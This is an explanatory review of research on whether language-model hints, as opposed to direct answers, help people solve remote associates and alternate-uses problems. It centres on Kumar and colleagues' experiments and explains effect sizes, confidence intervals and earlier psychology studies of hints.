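# Hints or answers: how language-model guidance that withholds the solution affects human problem-solving

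## What counts as withholding the answer, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help someone with a problem by stating the solution, or by withholding it and offering guidance that might lead them to it. Ordinary chatbots mostly state the solution, while many tutoring tools withhold it on the theory that people learn little from an answer they did not have to work for. Learning researchers call this choice the assistance dilemma.

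*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on both kinds of help using remote associates problems, which give three words and ask for a fourth that goes with each of them. In an example from the paper, the three words are shelf, log and worm, and the answer is book, which makes bookshelf, logbook and bookworm.

### Four replies to one puzzle

A direct answer is help that states the solution to the problem the person is working on, however much explanation comes with it. For example, if someone stuck on shelf, log and worm asks an assistant for help, the reply "Book, as in bookshelf, logbook and bookworm" is a direct answer.

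The alternative is guidance, which is help that deliberately withholds the solution and offers hints, questions or strategies instead. A model that offers vague encouragement because it cannot find the solution is not giving guidance in this sense, since the withholding is not deliberate.

A hint is information that narrows the search for a solution without stating it. For example, if a puzzle asks for one word that forms a compound with "shelf", "worm" and "log", a hint might be "The word goes in front of shelf and worm, but after log." The person still has to come up with "book", but can now rule out any word that only goes before "log".

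"What do people keep on a shelf, and does any of it go with worm?" is a leading question. It narrows the search and asks for a response. Socratic tutoring takes more than one such question, because it uses a series of them to lead the learner to produce the answer. *SocraticRepair* (2026), a paper on teaching programmers, describes a tutor who keeps probing the learner's assumptions and asks them to reconsider their reasoning, so each question has to depend on what the learner just said. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, built a tutor of this kind for adults learning to write equations about fences. Their model received the problem, the correct equation and a written explanation, with an instruction to withhold the answer and ask questions. It offered help only after the learner had made an attempt, whereas many other tools offer it beforehand.

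Finally, the assistant could say, "Write down five words that go with each of the three, then look for one that turns up in every list." This general strategy contains nothing about "book" and would work equally well for any other remote associates problem. A person could use it on the next puzzle, unlike the hint about word order.

There is no sharp line between guidance and answers. The hint "You read it, and libraries lend it" withholds the word "book" but leaves almost nothing to find. Tutoring software from before language models was designed to move gradually from guidance to answers. *Hint sequence*, a glossary entry from the learning-science centre LearnLab, describes systems that give a more specific hint each time the student asks, ending with the "bottom-out hint". In many systems this last hint gives the answer, so a student can get it by clicking quickly through the earlier ones.

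Scaffolding is temporary support that lets a learner do what they could not yet do alone, and that the tutor then withdraws, so it is harder to identify from a single reply. The term goes back to *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which describes a tutor helping each child build a wooden pyramid puzzle, a task that "would be beyond his unassisted efforts." In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) complains that the word has since come to cover almost any support for learning. He wants to keep two features of the original: the tutor keeps checking what the learner can do and adjusts the help to fit, and the help fades as the learner improves. He argues that without fading, the person and the tool are just doing the job together.

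By that standard, none of the four replies is scaffolding in itself. A hint becomes part of scaffolding if the assistant gives it because this particular person needs it, and gives less help next time. A chatbot that offers the same list of associations with every puzzle is giving guidance but not scaffolding. Researchers and companies often use the two words interchangeably, so a tutor described as scaffolding may provide only guidance.

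### Solving it with help, and solving the next one alone

Experiments on this subject usually have an assisted phase, in which participants have help, and an unassisted test, in which nobody does, and success means something different in each.

A person can get the puzzle right by copying "book" from the model's reply, without even reading the puzzle's three words. The score in the assisted phase therefore reflects both the person and the model, and mostly the model when it gives direct answers, so only the unassisted test shows what the person can do alone.

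Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that are measurable during practice or straight after it. They define learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer, meaning success on problems that differ from those practised. Their review of experiments on memory and motor skills concludes that a single change to how people practise can improve one while harming the other. The conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

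This could happen with word puzzles. Someone working alone on *shelf*, *log* and *worm* might try *cabin*, then *library*, then run out of time. The failed attempts lower their score but give them practice at searching for words. Giving them the answer, *book*, removes both the failures and the practice. Remembering *book* doesn't help with the next puzzle, which has three different words and a different solution.

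This trade-off is not guaranteed, though. A person who stares at three words and thinks of nothing has not practised much either, and a solved example can teach something about how the puzzles work, such as that the missing word may come before one clue and after another. Assisted and unassisted scores can move in opposite directions, but it takes experiments to find out whether they do in a particular case.

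Much research has blurred the distinction between learning and performing better with AI help. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, point to a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies. It set out to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning, but reported an effect on academic performance. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on how universities measure learning, 51 of the studies contributed to the performance estimate. Nine of these let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. An average over studies like these cannot separate what students learned from what ChatGPT wrote.

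Testing people without the help fixes the worst of this problem but not all of it. By Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, a test a few minutes after practice still measures something close to performance, since what people can do today may be gone in a week. Yan and colleagues therefore want delayed tests and transfer tests. Some experiments include them. For example, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students at the end of a study session and again about a week later.

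Unaided ability may not always be the right thing to measure. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors, holds that a learning assistant should be judged by what students can do without it. That seems right for a student with an exam ahead. But Pea notes that some activities are impossible without computers, and it makes little sense to ask how people would manage those alone. The unassisted test matters most for skills that people will at some point need without the tool, or will need to judge its output.

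### Three groups and a test without help

The standard experiment randomly assigns people to three groups. A control group works without a language model, a second group gets direct answers, and a third gets guidance. All three work on the same kind of problem, then take the same test without help. Random assignment should make the groups roughly equal in ability, vocabulary and patience at the start, so a difference in test results that is too large to be chance must come from the difference in help.

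Kumar and colleagues used this design. *Beyond Access* (2026) makes a similar three-way comparison in undergraduate statistics, but replaces the group that always receives answers with one that has unrestricted access to a language model. Other studies also make this change. Students with unrestricted access can ask the model for hints as well as answers.

A study with three groups allows several comparisons. Comparing guidance with direct answers shows which kind of help is better, which is what a company needs to know if its users will have an assistant either way and it only has to choose the setting. Comparing guidance with no help shows whether guidance helps at all. A teacher deciding whether to bring a tutoring program into the classroom needs this second comparison, because the better of two kinds of help may still be worse than no help.

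Many studies compare help either with another kind of help or with no help, but not with both. Asher and colleagues compare Socratic tutoring with two sorts of explanation and with simply seeing the correct answer, but nobody in their experiment practised without feedback. This was reasonable, since seeing the correct answer is a realistic minimum for a learner, but it means the study measures guidance only against other help. Contractor and Reyes point out that comparing AI with an active alternative measures its value relative to that alternative, not its absolute effect on learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI assistant and then took the assistant away, but they had no separate group for guidance. *Looking beyond the hype*, a Technical University of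 Munich summary of a critique by Bauer and colleagues, lists missing control groups and reliance on students' own reports of their learning among the field's weaknesses.

A "no help" condition rarely means no help at all. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants in both groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. Contractor and Reyes gave their control group access to Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website. A language model has to help people more to show a benefit over control groups like these than over people working unaided.

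Reading a hint and acting on it also takes longer than copying a word. If participants work at their own pace, the group with direct answers may finish early, and any difference between the groups could then reflect the amount of practice as well as the kind of help. Contractor and Reyes avoided this by giving everyone the same maximum time. That makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out what people would do with the minutes they saved.

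### Effect sizes, intervals and who asked for the hints

An invented example shows how to read the results of such experiments. In it, 300 people, 100 in each group, attempt ten word puzzles in the assisted phase and ten new ones in the unassisted test.

| Group (invented figures) | Average solved in assisted phase | Average solved in unassisted test |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Direct answers | 9.5 | 4.0 |
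| Guidance | 5.5 | 4.5 |

On the test, the guidance group beats the direct-answer group by half a puzzle. To compare that with a study that used an algebra exam marked out of 100, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the SD is 2 puzzles in every group, the effect is (4.5 − 4.0) / 2 = 0.25 SD. If scores also follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average person from the middle of the comparison group to ahead of about 60 percent of it. Papers often report such effects as Cohen's *d* or Hedges' *g*, which differ only in small technical corrections.

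The same guidance group scores 0.25 SD lower than the group that had no help. A study without this no-help control group would have reported only the +0.25 and concluded that guidance was the better choice.

An effect of 0.25 SD is large compared with the median of 0.10 SD in a survey that Contractor and Reyes cite, in which the education economist Matthew Kraft covered 747 randomised trials of educational programmes with standardised test outcomes. But it is much easier to raise scores on a short quiz about a skill people practised ten minutes ago than on a standardised test at the end of a school year. The size of an effect in SD also depends on who is tested. A difference of half a puzzle in average scores is a larger effect among people of similar ability, because their scores vary less.

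With only 100 people per group, chance could also produce a difference like this. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here the interval is roughly 0.25 ± 0.28 SD, or −0.03 to 0.53. It just includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with one twice as large as the estimate. With four times as many people and the same estimate, the interval would be half as wide, from 0.11 to 0.39.

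When a study has three groups, comparing two of them with the third does not establish whether those two differ from each other. In the invented data, direct answers do clearly worse than no help (−0.5 SD, with an interval from −0.78 to −0.22), while the interval for guidance against no help includes zero. But comparing answers with guidance shows no clear difference, so the data do not support the conclusion that answers do harm and guidance does not.

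Random assignment determines who is offered hints, but people can ignore them. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered hints, whether or not they use them. Contractor and Reyes argue that this may be the relevant figure for a college, which can permit AI but cannot make students use it. The effect on people who use the hints is larger. If only half of the guidance group in the invented example had read their hints, and unread hints had no effect, the −0.25 SD difference from no help would imply an effect of about −0.5 SD among the readers.

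Researchers cannot safely compare people who *chose* hints with people who chose answers. Suppose 100 people work on the same puzzles with a chatbot that gives them whichever they request. The 30 who ask for hints are keen puzzlers who would have solved six of the ten test problems anyway, while the other 70 would have solved four. Even if the chatbot changes nobody's score, the people who asked for hints solve two more problems, a difference of one standard deviation. This self-selection makes a difference that existed beforehand look like an effect of the hints.

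Liu and colleagues asked participants in their second experiment how they had used the assistant. Some had mostly wanted answers, while others had wanted hints or clarifications, and they warn that differences between these groups are not necessarily causal. They had tested participants before the experiment, which can help show whether the groups started at a similar level, but the test consisted of three easy fraction problems. Two people who can both subtract a third from five sixths may still differ a good deal in how long they will persist with something hard.

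## Does guidance beat a direct answer on remote associates problems?

Guidance did not beat a direct answer in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. People who practised with guidance from a language model later solved fewer remote associates problems alone than people who practised with no help, and probably fewer than people who had read the answers. But the guidance was a fixed message that participants could not reply to, and practice lasted three minutes. A different kind of guidance might well do better.

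### Three puzzles with help, then two without

Kumar and colleagues recruited 640 fluent English speakers in the US and UK through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The session took about ten minutes and paid $1.30. Participants first took a verbal fluency test, in which they had one minute to list as many words as they could starting with a given letter, such as F. They listed 13.3 on average. The researchers collected this score so that their analysis could account for verbal fluency, because people with weaker English tend to do worse on remote associates problems whatever help they get.

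In the assisted phase that followed, participants had one minute for each of three problems. The problems came from a standard set by the psychologists Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman, and the researchers left out the hard ones after pilot tests. The control group saw only the three words. Everyone else also saw a message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The message began to appear five seconds after the puzzle, one character at a time, and contained either the answer or guidance. A note on the screen said that participants could use it freely.

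Everyone had to wait the full minute before moving on, so copying the answer saved no time. But the groups did different amounts of work in that minute, since someone who typed in the model's answer after ten seconds had nothing to do for the remaining fifty.

All participants then played the video game Snake for a minute, which was meant to make them forget some of what they had just done. The unassisted test followed, with two new problems. Participants again had up to a minute for each, but could now move on as soon as they submitted an answer. The researchers never told participants whether their answers were right, in practice or in the test.

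### What the guidance looked like

The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as "a supportive coach" and avoid giving the solution directly. It had to list five associated words for each of the puzzle's three words, encourage the person to look for connections, and suggest jotting the words down on paper. This design had some basis in earlier studies, which found that seeing related words and writing responses by hand can both help people with such puzzles.

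The paper prints three of the resulting messages beside the direct answers. One puzzle has the words *flake*, *mobile* and *cone*, and the answer group saw "Snow (Snowflake, Snowmobile, Snowcone)". The guidance group saw these lists, followed by some encouragement:

- *flake*: snow, cereal, skin, coconut, pastry
- *mobile*: phone, sculpture, home, device, car
- *cone*: ice cream, volcano, traffic, pine, speaker

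The first word in the lists is the solution. This is answer leakage, where a hint reveals the solution it is supposed to withhold. Anyone who tried the listed words in order against the other two clues would have solved the puzzle on the first attempt.

The other two messages have the opposite problem. For *dream*, *light* and *break*, the answer is *day*, which appears in none of the lists. GPT-4o offered *sleep*, *subconscious*, *nightmare*, *fantasy* and *aspiration* for *dream*, and *fracture*, *pause*, *vacation*, *interruption* and *opportunity* for *break*. For *aid*, *rubber* and *wagon*, the answer is *band*, and the list for *wagon* was *cart*, *horse*, *transport*, *carry* and *goods*. The puzzle calls for a word that joins with each clue to make a compound or a common phrase, but most of these words resemble the clue in meaning or belong to the same scene. There are exceptions,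 such as *first* for *aid* and *candle* for *light*, but someone who modeled their search on the lists would mostly have looked for the wrong kind of word.

It is debatable whether these messages contain hints if a hint has to narrow the search, since fifteen loosely related words arguably widen it. Three examples are too few to tell how often GPT-4o gave away the answer or sent people in the wrong direction, but they show that the guidance group did not get a consistent kind of help.

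### Ten points below no help

The answer group did best while help was available, as expected, because they could see the answer. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), a study of about 30 people, likewise found that AI assistance improved accuracy in a word-guessing game by 0.58 SD while it was available, and made people faster.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the guidance group scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group on the unassisted test (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The p-value was 0.005, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If guidance made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 5 of every 1,000 such experiments.

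If ten people from each group attempted two puzzles each, the guidance group would solve about two fewer of its twenty than the control group. The gap is at least 0.2 SD on a single puzzle, because the SD of right-or-wrong scores cannot exceed 50 percentage points. Averaging each person's score over two puzzles reduces the variation, so the gap on that measure is probably between 0.25 and 0.3 SD, a substantial difference for three short messages to produce.

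The researchers also registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not have chosen this comparison after seeing the results.

The answer group did not differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.682), nor did the guidance group from the answer group (p = 0.064). The paper does not state the size of either difference, but both can be estimated from the p-values if the three groups were about equal in size. By that estimate, the answer group was roughly 3 points below the control group, and the guidance group roughly 8 points below the answer group.

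These estimates have wide intervals. The interval for answers compared with no help runs from about 11 points worse to about 5 points better, so the experiment does not establish that reading answers is harmless. The interval for guidance compared with answers runs from about 16 points worse to almost exactly level. Guidance may have been as good as answers, but the data leave almost no possibility that it was better.

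In the results section, Kumar and colleagues describe the gap between guidance and answers as a trend and advise caution. In the discussion, they state without that caution that people who received guidance "performed worse in the test round compared to those who received direct answers", and suggest that direct answers can sometimes be more effective than frameworks or strategies. They made the same unqualified statement in their September 2024 preprint. A p-value of 0.064 is some evidence for it, and the 0.05 cutoff is a convention, but readers who see only the discussion will think the experiment settled the matter. The experiment did find, with reasonable confidence, that this guidance was worse than no help.

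### Were there 630 people or 1,260?

Even that finding is probably less certain than its p-value suggests. The published analysis has 1,256 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of data points minus the number of quantities the analysis estimates. It estimates four quantities (a baseline, two differences between groups, and the effect of verbal fluency), so there are 1,260 data points, or two puzzles for each of 630 people.

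The researchers therefore seem to have treated each person's two results as if they came from two different people. Analyzing each person's average score, as the paper's methods section seems to describe, would have given about 626 degrees of freedom. Someone who solves one of these puzzles is more likely to solve another, so two results from one person carry less information than one result each from two people. Ignoring this makes the intervals too narrow.

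When everyone has two results and the correlation between them is *r*, the corrected interval is wider by a factor of √(1 + *r*). With a correlation of 0.3, the interval for the gap between guidance and no help would run from about 1.5 to about 20 points instead of 2.7 to 18.6. It would reach zero only at a correlation of nearly 0.8, which is unlikely for two word puzzles that people either solve or don't. So the main result most likely holds, but the evidence for it is weaker. The comparison between guidance and answers, which was already not significant, also becomes a little more uncertain.

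### Harder puzzles and lower self-ratings

Before and after the experiment, participants used a slider to estimate what percentage of people they were more creative than. The average estimate was 46.4% at the start. It fell in all three groups, and by more than twice as much in the guidance group as in the control group.

The guidance group also found the test problems hardest, although the average difficulty rating across the experiment was only a little above the middle of a four-point scale. The control group was the most likely to agree that the first three problems had been helpful. The share who agreed was about 5% lower in the answer group and 7% lower in the guidance group. Attitudes to AI in daily life barely changed, except for a slight improvement among people who had received answers.

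Kumar and colleagues suggest that reading the model's associations reduced people's sense that the creative work was their own. The ratings may instead reflect how people had done on the test. Participants answered these questions after it, and the guidance group had done worst. People who have just failed to solve two puzzles will tend to call them difficult and think less of their own creativity. The researchers report no significance tests for the ratings, so some of the smaller differences may also be noise.

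The ratings are still useful because they show that the guidance group, which did worse, also felt worse. People sometimes enjoy help that does them no good, or feel that they are learning when they are not, but that doesn't seem to have happened here.

### New uses for an old tyre

In a companion experiment in the same paper, 460 people took the Alternate Uses Test, in which they had to think of creative uses for an everyday object. One example in the paper is using a pair of trousers as a makeshift flag. Unlike remote associates problems, this task has no single correct answer, and good responses are unusual ones.

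Participants had two minutes to think of uses for each of three objects, drawn from a tyre, trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle. They then played Snake for a minute and thought of uses for one more object without help. The control group again worked alone throughout. A second group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each of the first three objects, such as hanging the tyre from a tree as a swing. These ideas are the nearest equivalent to a direct answer in a task with no single correct answer.

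The third group instead saw seven strategies phrased as questions. The questions followed SCAMPER, a brainstorming technique in which people consider substituting, combining, adapting, modifying, repurposing, eliminating or reversing parts of an object. For the tyre, the questions included what might happen if someone removed or simplified parts of it. The researchers told GPT-4o not to give examples.

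The questions had an important advantage over the word lists because they could not leak a solution. They also apply to a bottle as well as to a tyre, so anyone who remembered them could use them in the test.

The researchers scored originality from 1 to 5 using a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated with those of human judges at 0.81 overall and above 0.88 for these five objects. During the assisted phase, the three groups did not differ significantly in originality. The ideas that the model showed participants averaged 3.25, nearly half a point higher than the ideas those participants submitted.

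In the test, the strategies group produced less original ideas than the control group (p = 0.009). The group that had seen ideas did about as well as the control group, and its advantage over the strategies group was not significant. The pattern closely matches the one for word puzzles:

| Comparison in the unassisted test | Word puzzles: accuracy | Alternate uses: originality |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance or strategies against no help | Worse (p = 0.005) | Worse (p = 0.009) |
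| Answers or ideas against no help | No clear difference (p = 0.682) | No clear difference (p = 1.000) |
| Guidance or strategies against answers or ideas | No clear difference (p = 0.064) | No clear difference (p = 0.126) |

All of these p-values are corrected for the three comparisons in each experiment. In both experiments, the estimate in the bottom row favours answers but narrowly misses significance. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, though the tasks are too different to pool. There is little if any support here for the idea that withholding the solution protects people's unaided ability.

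The strategies also made people's ideas more alike. Kumar and colleagues measured this by converting each idea into a set of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how far apart the ideas were. In the assisted phase, each person in the strategies group had a narrower range of ideas than people in either other group. In the test, without the strategies, their range was still narrower than in the control group (p = 0.017), but not significantly narrower than in the group that had seen ideas. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven ideas at random from different participants, the ideas from the strategies group were more alike in the test as well. People who all ask what they could substitute, combine or reverse may come up with similar ideas.

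Other researchers, interviewed in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describe preliminary evidence from outside the laboratory that people's ideas stay more uniform after they stop using AI. In the experiment with tyres and bottles, however, the lasting effect appeared in people who had seen strategies, and there was no clear sign of it in people who had seen ready-made ideas.

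Part of this may instead be due to less practice at producing ideas. The strategies group wrote down significantly fewer ideas than the control group in the assisted phase, perhaps because reading and applying the questions took time. But the groups did not differ in how many ideas they produced in the test, so the lack of practice did not make the strategies group slower.

### Three minutes with a list of words

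The word-puzzle experiment gave participants very little to learn. People in the control group never found out the answers to puzzles they failed to solve, or that a word they had typed was wrong. Only the answer group consistently saw solutions, three in all, each with the compounds spelled out. Seeing them produced no measurable benefit, so three minutes of guidance was unlikely to produce one either.

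The 10.6-point gap more plausibly reflects a short-lived change in how people approached the next two puzzles, because the test began about a minute after practice ended. Guidance probably didn't destroy a skill people had built over a lifetime of using English. Kumar and colleagues mention fatigue and dependence on the model's lists as possible causes, and call for studies of the mechanism. They did not retest people later, so we don't know whether the gap lasted even ten minutes.

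Fatigue is a real possibility because the guidance was long. The message for *flake*, *mobile* and *cone* has about 80 words, compared with four in the direct answer. At four words a second, reading the message takes 20 seconds, a third of the time available for the puzzle. The guidance group read three such messages, while the control group spent that time thinking about the clues. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in length may have influenced the results. An extra group reading 80 words of irrelevant text would have helped separate the effect of guidance from the effect of reading.

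The guidance also could not respond to participants. Someone who had already thought of *snow* got the same kind of message as someone who had thought of nothing, and neither could ask a question or propose a word. The guidance was therefore not scaffolding in Pea's sense, and it stopped all at once instead of fading. The paper acknowledges that real chatbot use involves more back-and-forth. Without that interaction, the experiment provides little evidence about interactive Socratic tutoring.

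It is also unclear how hard participants tried in the test. They could move on as soon as they submitted anything, and the paper reports how many answers were right but not how long participants spent on them. If guidance left participants tired or discouraged, some may have typed any word just to finish, which would lower their scores even if they were no worse at solving puzzles.

Online experiments also have trouble preventing participants from using AI on a test meant to be unassisted. *Borrowed or kept?*, a three-group reasoning experiment that likewise ends with a phase without AI, excluded 69 of the 900 people who started because they appeared to have used AI in the group that was supposed to work without it. Kumar and colleagues describe a basic attention check, which 99% of participants passed, but no check for outside help. Participants had one minute per puzzle, so consulting another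 chatbot would have been difficult but possible. Cheating would bias the comparison only if some groups cheated more than others, and there is no particular reason to think that the control group did.

The guidance in the experiment was worse than leaving people alone, possibly because of its length, inflexibility or poor choice of words. These problems limit how much anyone should conclude about better guidance.

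### Newer models and later studies

Language models have improved a great deal at this task. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, 50 people averaged 13.2 on a remote associates test, while GPT-4 averaged 24.2. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) described such tests as saturated, meaning that leading models do so well that the tests no longer reveal much about their abilities. If the experiment were repeated today, the answer group would probably have an even larger lead in the assisted phase. A current model might also choose more useful associated words, although a model that is better at solving puzzles is not necessarily better at helping people solve them.

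No direct replication of the word-puzzle experiment appears to have been published by late 2026. A replication would be cheap and short, and small changes to the design would answer some of the objections to the original. Researchers could match the length of the messages, tell people whether their answers were right, use ten test problems instead of two, and test everyone again the next day.

Some related work suggests that help from another person can hinder people on these puzzles even when no AI is involved. In the two experiments of *Does collaboration improve or impede finding remote associations?*, pairs of people who worked jointly solved fewer remote associates problems than people who worked in parallel, and took longer to reach correct solutions. In the first experiment, successive ideas were also closer in meaning when people worked jointly. Working with a partner differs from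 reading a list of words on a screen, but the finding makes it less surprising that a stream of suggestions could hinder problem-solving.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Bianchi and Zou (2026) analyzed conversations between people and an AI assistant in two studies of puzzle games, with 139 and 111 participants. People tended to do worse later without help if they had asked directly for solutions, and better if they had put their own thinking into words. Scores were also higher when the assistant had explained the current state of the puzzle, and lower when it had simply supplied the next move.

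These correlations do not necessarily contradict the word-puzzle experiment, in which answers did no worse than guidance, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for the solution. The help also differed. Unlike a prewritten list, an explanation of where a person stands in a puzzle depends on what that person has done so far.

A randomised comparison in a real course gives a stronger reason not to generalise from word puzzles. *Beyond Access* compared three groups of undergraduate statistics students, and those with a guided model had the highest average on all three quizzes taken without help. The gap was clearest on the last of these, where they scored 23 points higher than students with no model (interval 5 to 39). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the corresponding gap on the final exam could have been due to chance. Still, the estimate is in the opposite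 direction from the 10.6-point loss, and it comes from a subject where students had methods to learn and several weeks to learn them.

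## Why can a hint fail to help with a remote associates problem?

In a remote associates problem, people must find one word that goes with three others, such as *shelf*, *log* and *worm*. They can usually think of words that go with each one, so a hint helps only if it makes the shared word easier to find. Psychologists tested hints on these puzzles long before language models existed, and found that misleading words do harm and that even well-chosen ones often help little. These findings are less useful for explaining why GPT-4o's guidance lowered people's scores on later puzzles, which were unrelated to the words it had listed.

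### Guess, check, guess again

Sio, Lortie-Forgues and Marsh (2024), in *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving*, describe the search as repeatedly generating a candidate and checking it. People usually draw candidates from one of the three words at a time, and each guess depends partly on the one before. Someone who starts from *worm* might think of *earth*, find that it does not go with *shelf*, and then, only because of *earth*, think of *soil*, which also fails.

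Spreading activation is the usual explanation for how people come up with candidate answers. The theory holds that thinking of a word makes the words linked to it in memory easier to retrieve, and then the words linked to those. Puzzles should therefore be easier when the answer is closely linked to the clues, and several studies have found that they are. For example, *cream*, *skate* and *water* should lead quickly to *ice*, while *over*, *plant* and *horse* are only remotely linked to *power*.

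Close links to wrong words cause fixation, in which an unsuitable idea keeps coming back and blocks the search for a better one. In one experiment that Sio and colleagues describe, people did worse when the clues appeared next to words that were closely related to them but irrelevant to the answer. For example, the clues *tank*, *hill* and *secret* (answer *top*) came with *water*, *ant* and *hideout*. People's prior knowledge can also lead them to the wrong word. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than others on puzzles like *stolen*, *tax* and *private* (answer *property*), apparently because *stolen* made them think of *base*.

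It is less clear that a puzzle is harder just because its clues have many strong associates besides the answer. One 2022 study found that puzzles with many competing words and an answer closely linked to the clues were the easiest, while another from that year found them the hardest. Sio and colleagues' 2024 experiments fit the second result, since close links between clues and answer helped most when there was little competition. The evidence that *showing* people wrong words does harm is more consistent, and it matters more for guidance.

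People often find the answer all at once. Psychologists call this insight, which *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* describes as the sudden and unexpected realization of a solution. In *Deconstructing Insight*, Sandkühler and Bhattacharya (2008) asked people to rate how suddenly each solution came to them. For puzzles solved without a hint, people rarely chose the lowest rating, which was for solutions that appeared gradually. They also reported getting completely stuck on about a third of the puzzles, after 28 seconds on average.

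Remote associates problems are awkward to teach step by step because someone halfway through one may have nothing to show a tutor except a few wrong words. In algebra, a tutor can look at a half-finished solution and confirm that the first two lines are right.

### *Leaves*, then *apple*, *house*, *family*

If activation spreads by itself, a word related to the solution should help even if nobody says it is a hint. Smith, Sifonis and Tindell (1998) tested this in *Hints Do Not Evoke Solutions Via Passive Spreading Activation* with twelve remote associates problems, such as *apple*, *house* and *family* (the answer is *tree*). They wanted to explain incubation, in which people put a problem aside and solve it later. One theory was that people come across a hint by chance in the meantime, and it helps them without their noticing.

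The researchers first checked that their hint words affected memory. They asked 46 students to decide as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were real words. Students recognized the solution words in 583 milliseconds on average after a related word (*leaves*, for *tree*) and in 626 milliseconds after an unrelated one, suggesting that activation spread from the hint to the solution.

It did not spread far enough to solve the puzzle. In the next experiment, 55 students alternated between judging letter strings and attempting puzzles, with ten seconds for each puzzle. They attempted every puzzle twice, and the last string before the second attempt was either a related or an unrelated word. A third experiment repeated this with 152 students, about half of whom were told that some of the words were hints they should try to use. The table shows how many of the initially failed puzzles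 students solved on the second attempt.

| Group | After a related word | After an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, not told about hints (55 students) | 13% | 12% |
| Third experiment, not told about hints (79 students) | 10% | 13% |
| Third experiment, told to use the hints (73 students) | 16% | 12% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that related words help only people who deliberately use them. The third experiment provides good evidence that the instruction changed the effect of the words (p is about 0.007). The evidence that the words helped the instructed group is weaker (p is just under 0.06), as is the evidence that they hindered the others. The benefit was also small. Even students who knew about the hints and had seen a well-chosen one seconds earlier failed about five out of six of these puzzles.

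Participants knew that GPT-4o's message was there to help, so its guidance met the condition about deliberate use. But most of its words were linked only to a clue, whereas Smith and colleagues chose *leaves* because it was linked to the solution.

### Hints that people cannot report seeing

In 1997 Edward Bowden gave people anagrams and flashed hints on a screen too briefly for them to identify. People were fastest after seeing the solution and slowest after an unrelated word. In a second experiment he varied how long the hint stayed on screen. Hints relevant to the solution helped whether or not people could identify them, but unrelated words did harm only when people could identify them. This suggests that visible lists of loosely related words may do harm too, although rearranging letters is a different task from finding a common associate.

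*Where Does Eureka Come From?* (Ammalainen and Moroshkina, 2022) reports a less encouraging result with pictures. Each Russian anagram in the study had one solution but also contained a shorter word, as LACDEN contains both *candle* and *dance* in English. While 98 people worked on the anagrams, a picture appeared twice for about 17 milliseconds. It showed the solution, the shorter word, or a coloured square.

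The results tables in *Where Does Eureka Come From?* show that people solved 42% of the anagrams after a picture of the solution, 43% after the square and 37% after a picture of the wrong word. People also gave the wrong word as an answer, or considered and discarded it, in 21% of unsolved trials after seeing its picture, compared with 15% after the square. So the false hints did harm. The true hints didn't measurably raise the solution rate, but people more often described their correct solutions as sudden after seeing them.

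This result is one of several that conflict. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers, using similar materials, found that true hints helped, including those people could not identify.

Hidden hints also helped with the radiation problem, in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Two minutes into the problem, some students watched a short film containing 60 very brief flashes of a hint image, while others did arithmetic. Afterwards, 56% of those who watched the film (49 of 88) solved the problem, compared with 37% of those who did arithmetic (36 of 97).

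The hint may not have been fully hidden, because 55% of the first group later picked the right image out of four, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But those who picked correctly were hardly more likely to have solved the problem. The groups also did different tasks, since one watched a film while the other did sums. A stricter version used a puzzle in which people turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving three of them. Both groups saw the same screen, except that one saw a blank in place of the hint. Ten of the 38 people shown the hint solved the puzzle, compared with two of the 38 shown the blank.

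These results seem to conflict with the finding that *leaves* did not help students who were not trying to use it. The reason may be that the images contained more of the solution. An image that points to where the rays or coins should go contains much of the answer, whereas *leaves* is one of many words related to *tree* and does not combine with *apple*, *house* or *family* as the answer must. Pictures may also work differently from words.

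### Hints for *shelf*, *log* and *worm*

Someone might spend half a minute on *shelf*, *log* and *worm* and keep returning to *earth*. A tutor who knows the answer is *book* could try several kinds of hint.

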